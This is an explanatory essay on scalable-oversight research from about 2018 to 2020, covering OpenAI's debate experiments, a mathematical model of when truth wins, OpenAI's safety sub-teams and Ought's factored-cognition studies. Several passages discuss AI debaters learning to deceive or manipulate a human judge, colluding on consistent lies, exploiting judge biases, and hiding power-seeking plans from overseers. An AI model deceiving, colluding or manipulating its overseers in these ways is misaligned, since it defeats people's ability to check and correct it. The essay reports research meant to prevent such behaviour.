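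The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained to name a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of the handwriting. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a judge trained on four pixels was right 48.2%. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it had to name at the start. They took turns revealing pixels. Neither could falsify a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The winner was the player whose digit the judge then scored higher.

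The debaters were untrained and chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to look ahead. The program tries out many continuations, spends more tries on those that have gone well, and plays the move it has tried most. For each move, it made 10,000 tries, called rollouts, and consulted the judge at the end of each rollout. For every image, the researchers ran a game against each of the nine possible lies and counted the honest player as the winner only if it beat all nine.

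| | Random pixels | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Debate, no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| Four pixels | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

In the last column, the liar named no digit and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong, so it could change its lie in response to what the honest player revealed. With four pixels, this removed more than half of the benefit of debate. When the honest player also had to move first, it won only 51.0% of the four-pixel games, barely better than with random pixels. Making the liar commit to a digit helps because the honest player then has to refute only one story, which is also why Alice may not switch to Hawaii.

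Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The researchers suspected this was because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

The experiment shows that the honest debater has the advantage in this particular game when both sides search well. It does not show that self-play would lead agents to be honest, because the researchers assigned the roles and the debaters did not learn. Pixels are also unusually safe evidence, since a debater cannot invent them the way it could invent claims in natural language.

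In a second game, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a third person, the judge, does not. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles to show where they mean, but each may reveal only one pixel, which is guaranteed to be genuine. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and Alice says so, while Bob claims it is a dog. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit to an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice draws a thin rectangle around it and replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom. Bob has to make his story fit more and more facts, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it.

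The judge can learn about more than the one pixel that is revealed. If Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob knows she is lying, he can reveal that pixel and win, so his silence amounts to agreement. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew the game. But they only played it informally and published no win rates, and people playing colleagues for fun may not try as hard to deceive as a trained system would. They wrote in a blog post that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, in fairness to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie takes mental effort. An AI system might not need that allowance. OpenAI ran more systematic debates between people in 2019.

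### The researchers' own worries

Irving and colleagues spent much of the paper on ways debate might fail, starting with the judge. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, especially if his case rests on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The researchers suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, selecting people who are less prone to the bias, training them, or finding out which questions people cannot judge and avoiding them.

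In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving proposed testing this with job applications. Social scientists had sent employers pairs of identical résumés, one under a white-sounding name and one under a black-sounding name, and the white-sounding names got more replies. A debater could warn the judge about this bias, but could also exploit it. The test has a clear standard because the name should make no difference to how a résumé is judged. Irving also worried that if judging turns out to need human-level ability, anyone who trains a model to judge must first align that model, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve.

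Debates may also be too technical for the judge to follow. The researchers imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Because she has committed to the *first* mistake, she cannot switch to another lemma when Bob defends this one, and the debate narrows to a single inference. The judge still has to check that inference without knowing what most of its terms mean. The researchers expected this to make readers uneasy and wanted experiments to determine whether people can do it.

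Another worry was that a system trained to convince people might learn to deceive them. The researchers preferred to keep the game adversarial rather than reward both agents whenever both are honest, because the designers have no independent measure of honesty and the agents could collude on a consistent set of lies. For the extreme case, in which an agent manipulates the judge into doing something dangerous, they suggested keeping statements so short that manipulation would take several of them, which would give the opponent time to warn the judge. Christiano was less confident in the forum thread on Irving and colleagues' proposal, where he wrote that he thought short statements helped but was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack".

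Training might also fail to converge. Both agents could learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to expose them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent such cycles by making an agent play against older versions of its opponent, but no theory guarantees that self-play converges.

Statistical questions are difficult for a different reason. To debate the average height of everyone in the world, Alice and Bob would have to halve the population repeatedly until they reached one person, as they did with the primes. Irving knew a shortcut for this case. If a person is picked at random and each debater is penalized by the square of the error in its guess, the best guess is the true average. He had no such remedy for a forecast like rain tomorrow, which a model might base on patterns in years of weather data that it couldn't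 state as an argument. Simulations with chance events raise another problem, which the researchers left open. Alice could choose the "random" outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable.

The forum reader raised a related objection about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. The paper's proposed solution was for debaters to state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only overconfident claims. But even a well-calibrated Alice will be overconfident about some of her points, and Bob can spend his time looking for those. Christiano thought some mechanism could probably fix this, but the paper does not contain one.

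### When does the truth win?

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled several of these worries mathematically using "feature debate", a simplified game based on the MNIST experiment. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on some of them. The debaters give their answers, then take turns revealing features, one each per round. The judge starts with accurate odds for every possible world and updates them correctly, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

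If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the true answer wins, because either debater alone can reveal them all. With just one more feature, the debate can fail. For some questions the worst-case error is then as large as possible, and for others the average error is half the scale.

Kovařík and Carey describe several ways this happens. Some questions are unfair to one side. If the question is whether ten switches are all on, and they are, the honest debater must reveal all ten, while the liar only has to talk about something else. A judge who thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off will still give the truth only a 1 in 32 chance after five rounds. Other debates are unstable, such as one about whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even. The last hidden switch determines the answer, and a judge who expects most switches to be off will swing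 confidently from one answer to the other as each new one turns out to be on. A liar can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest side must then use one or more rounds to explain it away, as Bob had to with the passport.

In a feature debate, the second speaker never does worse than the first, and a large advantage from speaking second means the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The MNIST results fit this rule. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player's win rate was 14 percentage points higher when it moved second. The gap was three points with commitment. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also reports a significant bias in favour of the second debater in debates between language models.

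The model gives better results when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as with the pros and cons of buying a car. The judge can then weigh each argument and add up the weights, so the order of speaking doesn't matter and each side presents its strongest arguments. Short debates can still mislead. If the arguments for a claim weigh 3, 1 and 1, and those against it weigh 2, 2 and 2, the full evidence favours "against" by 6 to 5, but after one round "for" leads by 3 to 2. The forum reader's concern about many weak arguments therefore arises even when nobody lies and the judge adds the weights correctly.

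The OpenAI team relied most on debaters making broad claims and then having to defend them. In feature debate, debaters can reveal facts but cannot make such claims. Without them, a debate over how many of sixteen items have some property could need sixteen rounds, whereas Alice and Bob needed four halvings to count the primes. Kovařík and Carey thought commitments and high-level claims seemed critical to debate's success and named them as a promising extension of the model. Their negative results therefore apply most directly to debates in which the judge cannot hold debaters to a broad claim.

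### How debate differs from amplification

Irving and colleagues called debate and amplification approximately equivalent. Mathematicians can define PSPACE by games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. Amplification combines the answers to every subquestion in a tree, while debate follows one path down a similar tree, towards the answer that the opponent thinks is wrong. To count the primes up to 16, amplification would add the counts from both halves of every range, but the debaters only had to follow the false counts down to 9. If strong opponents can never find a false answer, every answer in the tree is correct.

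The model that answers questions in amplification resembles one debater, and the model that combines the replies resembles the judge. A person, or a model that imitates one, asks the subquestions in amplification, whereas in debate the opponent asks them and wins by finding the most damaging one. Irving returned to the résumé example to explain why this difference matters. An opponent has a reason to ask whether the name influenced the hiring decision. People who never suspect themselves of racism may leave that question out when they split the decision into subquestions, and the bias then affects every answer.

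Short debates are powerful because an opponent can pick from far more possible moves than a person could list. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, one answer and one counter-answer are enough to find the best of 1,024, because the opponent will name a better place if there is one. Amplification would need ten levels of comparisons, like a knockout tournament. In the forum thread on Irving and colleagues' paper, Christiano made the related argument that an error deep in an amplification tree may never come up in training, but a debater who benefits from the error can steer towards it. He said this had been his main argument for debate in 2015.

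The methods also use different feedback. In debate, the judge scores the whole debate, and the debaters learn by reinforcement. In its simplest form, amplification trains a model to imitate the answer to each subquestion separately. This looks safer because no model is trained to win, but Irving wrote in the same thread that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely on that. Christiano expected amplification to combine imitation with reinforcement learning in the long run, which would bring it closer to debate. The paper describes how one could also bring the methods closer by training the model that asks subquestions as an adversary, or by training debaters on statements that people wrote. Irving thought it was too early to say which method would work better in practice.

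The advantage of short debates depends on how strong the debaters are. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving used the example of a world with exactly one black swan. Alice says that there are no black swans and that Bob could point to one if she were wrong. If Bob is too weak to find it, Alice wins with a false answer.

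## How OpenAI divided its safety work, 2018–2019

One of OpenAI's four safety sub-teams worked on debate and amplification. Irving (2019) sketched part of the organization's structure in *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for a talk that April, showing three branches: capabilities, safety and policy. Capabilities researchers worked on hard showpiece tasks, such as robotics and the video game Dota, and on learning algorithms, natural language and theorem proving. The policy branch tried to build trust between AI laboratories and between governments to avoid races, and considered what OpenAI should do with artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it built one.

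Irving described the goal of safety as building AI systems that "reliably do what humans want, even if we understood all the consequences", meaning that people would still approve of what a system does if they could see everything it leads to. He added that people can't see all the consequences, and that nobody can build AGI repeatedly and learn from the failures.

### Four sub-teams

| Sub-team | Irving's description | What it covered |
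|---|---|---|
| Reflection | "Learn by asking humans questions" | Amplification, debate |
| Clarity | "You can do task X, but what are you really thinking?" | Looking inside neural networks; later, removing bad thoughts |
| Robustness | "What happens if we train for the right objective?" | Uncertainty, disasters during training, bad behaviour on some inputs |
| Foresight | "How do neural networks scale?" | Whether and when AGI might arrive |

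The Reflection team was named for its goal of finding the answers people would endorse on reflection. It wanted AGI to be moral, honest and willing to accept correction, but had no satisfactory formal definition of these qualities, so it proposed to learn them from human feedback. Irving expected direct feedback to fail for very capable systems, so he proposed using AI to help people supervise them. Besides amplification and debate, he listed recursive reward modelling, a DeepMind proposal in which agents trained earlier help people evaluate the next one.

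The Reflection sub-team hoped to arrive at the right objective, and Robustness took that objective as its starting point. Clarity, which worked on interpretability, would check the trained system's reasoning. These three sub-teams therefore dealt with the objective or with what a system does with it, while the fourth, Foresight, had a separate subject.

### How much of the safety work was scalable oversight?

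OpenAI's public account of its safety work gave more than a quarter of its space to scalable oversight. The blog post *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) describes the plan for advanced AI as asking people what they want, training models on the answers, and optimizing AI systems to do well according to those models. Its three examples are debate, amplification and the 2017 work on human preferences. The post does not mention interpretability or scaling, although a post announcing a paper on human judgment had little reason to.

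Christiano and Amodei co-wrote all three papers, and Irving was the first author of the debate paper. Irving writes that he led the Reflection team in *Why I joined AISI*, an essay about his later move to the UK's AI Safety Institute. Christiano's position is less clear. Bergal (2019) placed him on OpenAI's safety team in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* but didn't name a sub-team, and Filan (2021) said on the podcast AXRP that he eventually ran the language model alignment team. An OpenAI employee later counted seven people on Reflection at the end of 2020 and described it as the main group there working on alignment, apart from interpretability.

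Amodei, a senior author of the debate and amplification papers, also worked on a quite different kind of safety work. 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* lists papers Amodei co-wrote on the growth of computing used in AI and on how training scales, both subjects that Foresight studied.

The slides don't list leaders or headcounts, so they don't show what share of the safety staff worked on scalable oversight in 2019. Scalable oversight was clearly the Reflection sub-team's bet, and OpenAI presented it as its way of aligning AGI. There is much less evidence that it guided the other three sub-teams.

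### Christiano's division of the problem

Reflection's focus on the training signal fits how Christiano divided the problem. In 2017 he listed three research directions: reliability and robustness, reward learning, and amplification. The last two concern the training signal. Reward learning gets it from people, and amplification extends it to questions people cannot judge alone.

Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) then gave alignment a narrow definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. Knowing more about H would make A a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. An aligned system can also misunderstand an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned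 system by mistake while trying to build an aligned one.

Christiano thought broader definitions of alignment were defensible, but that they included many problems that were much less urgent and probably needed different techniques. He had previously used the term "control problem", which covers any way of coping with an AI system whose preferences might differ from its operator's, including locking it in a secure box. He now used "alignment" to mean avoiding the difference in preferences altogether.

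Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), an overview from a conference talk, treats this problem as part of the larger one of making AI go well. Rohin Shah, summarizing it for an alignment research newsletter, described its top-level categories as alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. Only alignment involves an "alignment tax", the extra technical burden of making a system safe.

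The idea of a tax separates whether anyone can build an aligned system from how expensive that is. A method can work and still go unused if competitors save money by skipping it. The doubled computation in the 2018 amplification experiments was a tax of this kind. Researchers can try to lower the tax, and policy can make developers better able to pay it. Shah noted that the overview puts one part of policy work under paying the tax and another under handling AI's impacts.

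Christiano's overview separated the task of reducing the tradeoffs required for alignment from work on competence, impacts and the ability to accept those tradeoffs. He was mostly thinking of systems that learn, for which he divided the task into outer alignment, which concerns the training signal, and inner alignment.

Christiano had already written in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that it seemed a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective it was optimized for. Evolution optimized people for reproductive fitness, but people are not motivated to maximize it. By the same reasoning, a system could learn from a perfect training signal and still have a different motive.

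Barnes described to Filan how debate was supposed to reveal a system's motives. If overseers can get a system to tell them everything it knows, they can ask whether it is deceiving them. For example, one copy of the system proposes a plan, and a second copy replies that the first chose it because it would give the system a lot of power. If the second copy can support this claim, the judge penalizes the plan, and training moves away from systems with such intentions. If it cannot, a plan that otherwise looks good gets a good score.

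Christiano's definition also lowers the priority of ordinary robustness. Shah hoped that a system with the right motives would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so that gaps in its abilities would matter less. He still thought developers might need verification, transparency and adversarial training to make sure the motives were reliable. Barnes said that debate doesn't help when a system lacks knowledge, as when a robot walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are. OpenAI had a sub-team for such failures, so its safety work was broader than alignment as Christiano defined it.

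### The threshold argument

Irving believed that debate and amplification would work very well if the person judging met a threshold of both reasoning ability and morality, and would otherwise fail badly, with debate getting nowhere or ending in disaster. He thought that debate with a judge above the threshold could align systems much more capable than the judge, and he hoped this would extend to superintelligence.

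In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) explained why debate might help only when the judge is above some threshold of quality. Debaters learn whatever wins, so training amplifies both the judge's strengths and weaknesses. If a judge is biased but willing to change their mind when someone points this out, an honest debater can win by exposing the bias, and the verdict is better than the judge's first opinion. If the judge instead enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, debaters win by confirming it, and the verdict is worse than it would have been without a debate.

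Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention in connection with panels of judges, gives a calculable example of the same pattern. If 101 judges vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Small differences in individual accuracy around the 50% threshold therefore have large effects on the majority's accuracy.

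No such calculation existed for debate. Irving thought a mathematical model of the threshold was achievable, but he had not managed to build a satisfactory one. In the slides he wrote that the analogies with complexity theory supported the idea "a bit", but that it was "mostly an educated guess". Christiano shared that guess. Irving and Askell called it "only intuition" and gave two ways it could be wrong. There might be a wide middle range of judges for whom debate works partially, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

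Irving also felt that people were close to the threshold, which he recognized would be a suspicious coincidence. He suggested a historical explanation. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, then humans took over the world from about 70,000 BC. If crossing a similar threshold of reasoning ability set this off, high-technology civilization followed soon afterward, and people today would still be near that threshold.

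If people are near the threshold, this would explain why, but it is weak evidence that they are. The reasoning needed to build a civilization may differ from the reasoning needed to judge a debate between superhuman systems. History also provides little evidence about the moral part of the threshold, which Irving left out of this argument.

If people are only just good enough at judging for debate to work, small changes in the judge or the task could make it fail. Irving therefore wanted to measure the safety margin and increase it. He proposed taking a subject where the truth is known, rewarding successful lies more than successful honesty, and seeing how large the bonus must be before lying scores higher. The larger that bonus, the wider the margin. For example, suppose liars win 30% of their debates against honest opponents, and an honest win earns one point. Honesty then averages 0.7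 points per debate. Lying averages 0.3 points if a successful lie also earns one point, 0.6 if it earns two, and 0.75 if it earns two and a half, which is enough to beat honesty.

To increase the margin, Irving suggested studying people, imposing structure or politeness on debates, learning from fewer examples and having systems predict their own uncertainty. But better judges would not help when a debater was too weak to find a counterexample, as with the black swan, and he doubted that matching debaters through self-play would be enough. One remedy, which he called "sketchy", was to train on easy problems with known answers and hope the training carried over to hard ones. Another was to let a system search twice as long as usual and train it to predict what the longer search would find, but this would help only slightly.

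### Experiments with people in place of machines

Machine-learning experiments in 2019 could hardly test whether people are good enough judges of debates between AI systems. Flaws in human judgment might show up only in realistic discussions of questions involving values, and AI systems could not yet hold such discussions. So Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play the AI debaters as well as the judge. They wanted social scientists to run these experiments because most AI safety researchers had no training in designing studies of human behaviour.

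Each experiment would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. The debaters therefore had to be good at winning. If experimenters chose them at random, honesty might win only because nobody had practised lying. Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against each other and selecting those who won most often, but acknowledged that someone might still discover a better way to lie.

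Finding a suitable task was also difficult. It needs a right answer that the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, and a false answer that is plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, and the full argument should be too long for one side to write out. The judge must also be able to check something the debaters say, so a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be useless.

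Irving and Askell thought the game in which debaters reveal single pixels of a photograph was a good fit in many respects. Honest players won most of the informal games, but a judge could expose a human liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. Irving and Askell therefore did not want to run a full version without a more careful design.

A more realistic option was to have two experts debate in front of a layperson, with one expert assigned to lie. People at OpenAI tried this informally with theoretical computer science. One debate was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, that is, whether random choices let a computer solve more problems efficiently. The debaters prepared most of the transcript with little input from the layperson in the room. Even that layperson misunderstood the question and so chose the liar. The honest debater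 didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical circuit has any input that makes its output true. The liar claimed that a quantum algorithm could do it in roughly N² steps for N inputs. The honest debater answered that the time probably grows exponentially, and asked for the exact rule by which the supposed algorithm changes the computer's state. Each side could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater used its quote, that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, to show that the liar's rule broke this law. All the judges picked the honest side, including those who only read the transcript.

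The exchange shows how an argument about an unfamiliar field can narrow to a point that a layperson has some chance of following. But it is a single example, and Irving and Askell warned against treating it as data. The failed debate was arguably more useful for design, because it showed that honest debaters need to know what the judge has misunderstood.

They also considered tests based on known biases. One was the résumé experiment Irving had discussed, in which researchers had sent about 5,000 applications to employers who didn't know they were being studied. Participants in a debate version would know, which could change how they behaved. Researchers could also use choices between gambles, generating as many as they needed from a collection that reproduces 14 known biases. But a short expected-value calculation may settle a simple gamble, leaving the liar with no real chance of winning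 the debate.

Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", people unusually good at judging debates. They took the idea from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Because their goal was engineering, they could train judges, exclude poor ones or avoid questions that people judge badly. They also did not need to prove that debate works in general, since knowing that one set of rules is reliably better than another would already help.

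Irving and Askell worried most about false positives, in which a method passes an experiment but later fails. Human debaters who dislike lying, or have little practice at it, would make honesty look stronger than it is. Irving and Askell thought a negative result might be easier to trust, because they expected alignment to become harder as systems improved. A negative result would also leave more time to try other methods or to slow dangerous development through policy.

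Irving and Askell could not rule out that the approach, if it worked, would require tens of thousands of people to answer questions and judge debates, in a total of up to tens of millions of short sessions.

Several OpenAI researchers helped organize a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and continued to meet regularly with the social scientists there. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it was hiring social scientists full time for this work, and it was still trying to fill such positions in April, according to Irving's slides. Neither source includes the number of people it hired.

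OpenAI's experiments with human debaters followed in 2019. Barnes, who worked on them, told Filan that debate was much easier to simulate with people than amplification was. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge, however large the tree of arguments behind it. Amplification with a tree of 30 subquestions needs 30 different people if no one is to see the whole problem. The non-profit Ought, where Christiano sat on the board, had taken on the harder task of simulating amplification with people.

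## Ought's tests of whether people can split up reasoning, 2018–2020

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to study how machine learning could help people think. Its main project tested amplification's assumption that workers who each know very little about a problem can together solve what one person could solve with the whole problem in view. Ought called this approach factored cognition.

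In a talk that Ought (2019) summarized, Stuhlmüller said he wanted machines to eventually help with questions such as "Should I get this medical procedure?", for which there is no easy training signal. The models of the time could not reason well enough for the experiments, so people took their place.

### Money, people and the link to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018) describes a first grant of $525,000, combined with a separate donation from Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. It justifies the grant partly on the grounds that Christiano was excited by Ought's plans and "we trust his judgement". In February 2020 Ought (2020) announced another $3.8 million, about two thirds of it from Open Philanthropy and $900,000 from Christiano. Much of the case for funding these experiments came from Christiano's view of their importance. He had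 also devised the method under test, advised Ought's main donor, given money himself and joined Ought's board.

Ought and OpenAI shared people and advice, but their published accounts mention no joint experiments. OpenAI staff took part in Ought's 2018 trials. In 2019, Jeff Wu of OpenAI helped Ought adapt the language model GPT-2. That year Barnes and Long Ouyang, who were working on OpenAI's debates, also regularly commented on Ought's experiments. Barnes and colleagues thank Stuhlmüller and others at Ought for "helpful conversations". Erol Akbaba, a contractor, took part in both groups' experiments.

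Ought ran a joint project with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on whether a model could predict people's careful judgments from their quick ones. Amplification's distillation step needs something similar. Participants estimated the probability that political statements and rough numerical claims were true, repeating their estimates over several rounds with more time to think in each. Two of the researchers tried to predict the slow judgments by hand and did about as well as a simple model. Stuhlmüller spent about 400 hours on the project, and Ought (2018) concluded that the project had yielded relatively little scientifically.

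### Reading tests in 90-second pieces

For its own experiments, Ought built a web app called Mosaic. A participant opens a workspace containing one question and either answers it or writes subquestions for other participants. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They had about 90 seconds per workspace in most sessions.

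One person needs 5 to 10 minutes to answer such a question, but Ought (2018) estimated that a group using factored cognition needs at least one to two hours. Participants therefore finished only a few of the questions they started, and the time limit made them frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text could enter or leave a workspace, for instance to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants who had read everything and answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition worked.

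Stuhlmüller was reluctant to draw conclusions, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but doubted that the sessions had reached the difficult part of the problem. A question that one person can answer in ten minutes can show how much harder splitting makes the work, but not whether splitting lets a group do more than its members can do alone, as amplification requires.

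### Programming in relay

In the same months, Ben Goldhaber ran a looser experiment for Ought, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper. Players worked on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes to read the puzzle along with the notes and code that earlier players had left, add something useful, and hand their work over to a stranger. They did not have to divide the puzzle into subquestions, because Goldhaber wanted to see which strategies they would invent.

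Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in all. They solved four.

The low score is weak evidence about whether decomposition works. Each puzzle got an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, while a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, and Ought had no comparison group of solo programmers.

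In the longest relay, 41 players worked on one puzzle, and one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could both understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes. Other players opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step. Relays went better when someone left a job that the next player could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, though somebody had to understand the puzzle well enough to define that job.

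### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers piece by piece and had them evaluate answers that way instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If experts can already write good answers, there is no need to reproduce their skill from small steps, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Producing answers to interesting questions also required enormous trees of subquestions. Finally, a model in training can copy a demonstration but cannot learn from it how bad an imperfect copy is, whereas a judgment of which of two answers is better can serve as a reward.

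The new experiments used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to work out what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge, working under the same rules, decided which reply to trust. The process ended when a judge chose without asking any more questions. The experts could not falsify a quote or its position in the review, a rule similar to the one for pixels in OpenAI's image game.

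After several months Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the tricks they found worked only for music reviews. One tree ran for over two months, with 22 participants completing 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and never produced an answer to the original question. To make trees finish, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which made the game similar to debate. It also planned to give each subtask to several people and have them vote, since one careless mistake could let the dishonest expert win.

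### The film-review study

For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), Ought made the trees small enough to finish:

1. An expert reads one of a collection of Roger Ebert film reviews and writes a claim about it that the expert thinks is at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The expert supports the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. Another expert adds rebuttals, which must also be quotes.
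3. Participants who have not read the review each look at a single step. Some see the quotes and estimate how likely the subclaim is. Others see the subclaims and estimate how likely the main claim is if all of them are true.
4. The researchers combine the estimates for each step and accept the claim only if every step passes.

Unlike in OpenAI's version of debate, nobody judged the whole argument.

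One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement was being distributed around the world even though China had banned the film. In Ought's simplified version, the expert supported this claim with four subclaims: that the reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that it is spreading despite the ban. The argument has five steps, one from quotes to each of the four subclaims and one from the subclaims to the main claim.

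The last step is invalid, though the claim appears to follow because the film is political and the reviewer is excited that it is spreading. No subclaim establishes that the reviewer was excited to see the politics spread, and in fact the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked this gap. The opposing expert could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no sentence in a film review explains why someone else's argument about the review is invalid.

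Ought built 51 trees and had enough estimates to analyse 49 of them in full, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 estimates and compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0 participants saw only the claim, at depth 1 they also saw quotes, and at depth 2 they also saw subclaims. Participants evidently could not tell from the wording of the claim alone whether it was true. Their median estimate at depth 0 was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they guessed right on 20 of 51.

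Turning several estimates into a verdict requires two settings, a percentile and a threshold. If four people say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails if the threshold is higher than that. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true:

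| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Share of accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Verdicts that were right | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The best result was 34 correct verdicts out of 49, while rejecting every claim would have given 25, or 51%. Even the best result overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. The same procedure gave 55% at depth 0, where participants were only guessing. With two other pairs of settings, accuracy at depth 2 was 59% and 55%. Ought called the method "brittle" and said its results did not show a significant difference between depths 1 and 2. That comparison matters most for amplification, which relies on gains from adding levels.

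The best settings for depth 2 passed a step only if almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for it exceeded 23%, so one determined doubter could get an argument rejected. Such a rule helps when people are too trusting, as these participants were. Their average estimates were mostly above 50% even for claims that the experts had written to be false. But a sound argument is also easy to reject by mistake, because every step must pass. If each valid step had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, a sound five-step argument would pass only 59% of the time.

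To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. By its count, nine false claims passed and twelve true claims failed, although the accuracy it reports for these settings implies one fewer error. For eight of the nine false claims, judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments, such as an ambiguous claim or evidence that did not clearly support it, contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims. In six of the twelve, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, one review described at length the indignities that a woman named Ruth suffers in the film. The paragraph as a whole conveys approval of the film, but no single sentence in it does, so a participant who saw only short quotes had good reason to doubt the claim.

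Ought listed further limits of the study. Ought employees, who knew the study's purpose, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and looked for claims that suited depth-2 trees. The instructions changed slightly during data collection. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument and may have pieced together more context than they were supposed to have. Some depth-2 judges could also read more text than depth-1 judges, which makes the small difference between the two depths more disappointing.

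### From participants to language models

Ought wanted to try deeper trees and eventually claims about whole collections of books, but this was its last major experiment of the kind. Evans (2020) announced the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked there whether these were the final results, since they did not seem very conclusive, but nobody replied to him there.

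Ought's human participants had always been a temporary substitute for AI. In 2019 Ought wrote that it would eventually automate all of their work, and it had already tried GPT-2 on small parts of it. One system split up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On numerical puzzles, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog, the model had to propose steps like dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Its steps matched those of people 15% of the time. Ought called this "initial (weak) evidence" that the approach was promising.

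In February 2020 Ought (2020) said it still worked mostly with human experts. By October it had built Elicit, a tool for people who make forecasts, and planned to automate more and more of their reasoning. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) justified the choice by saying that "automating judgmental forecasting is a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking". The same post listed factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven". In December jungofthewon announced on LessWrong that Ought was adding research-assistant features based on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2.

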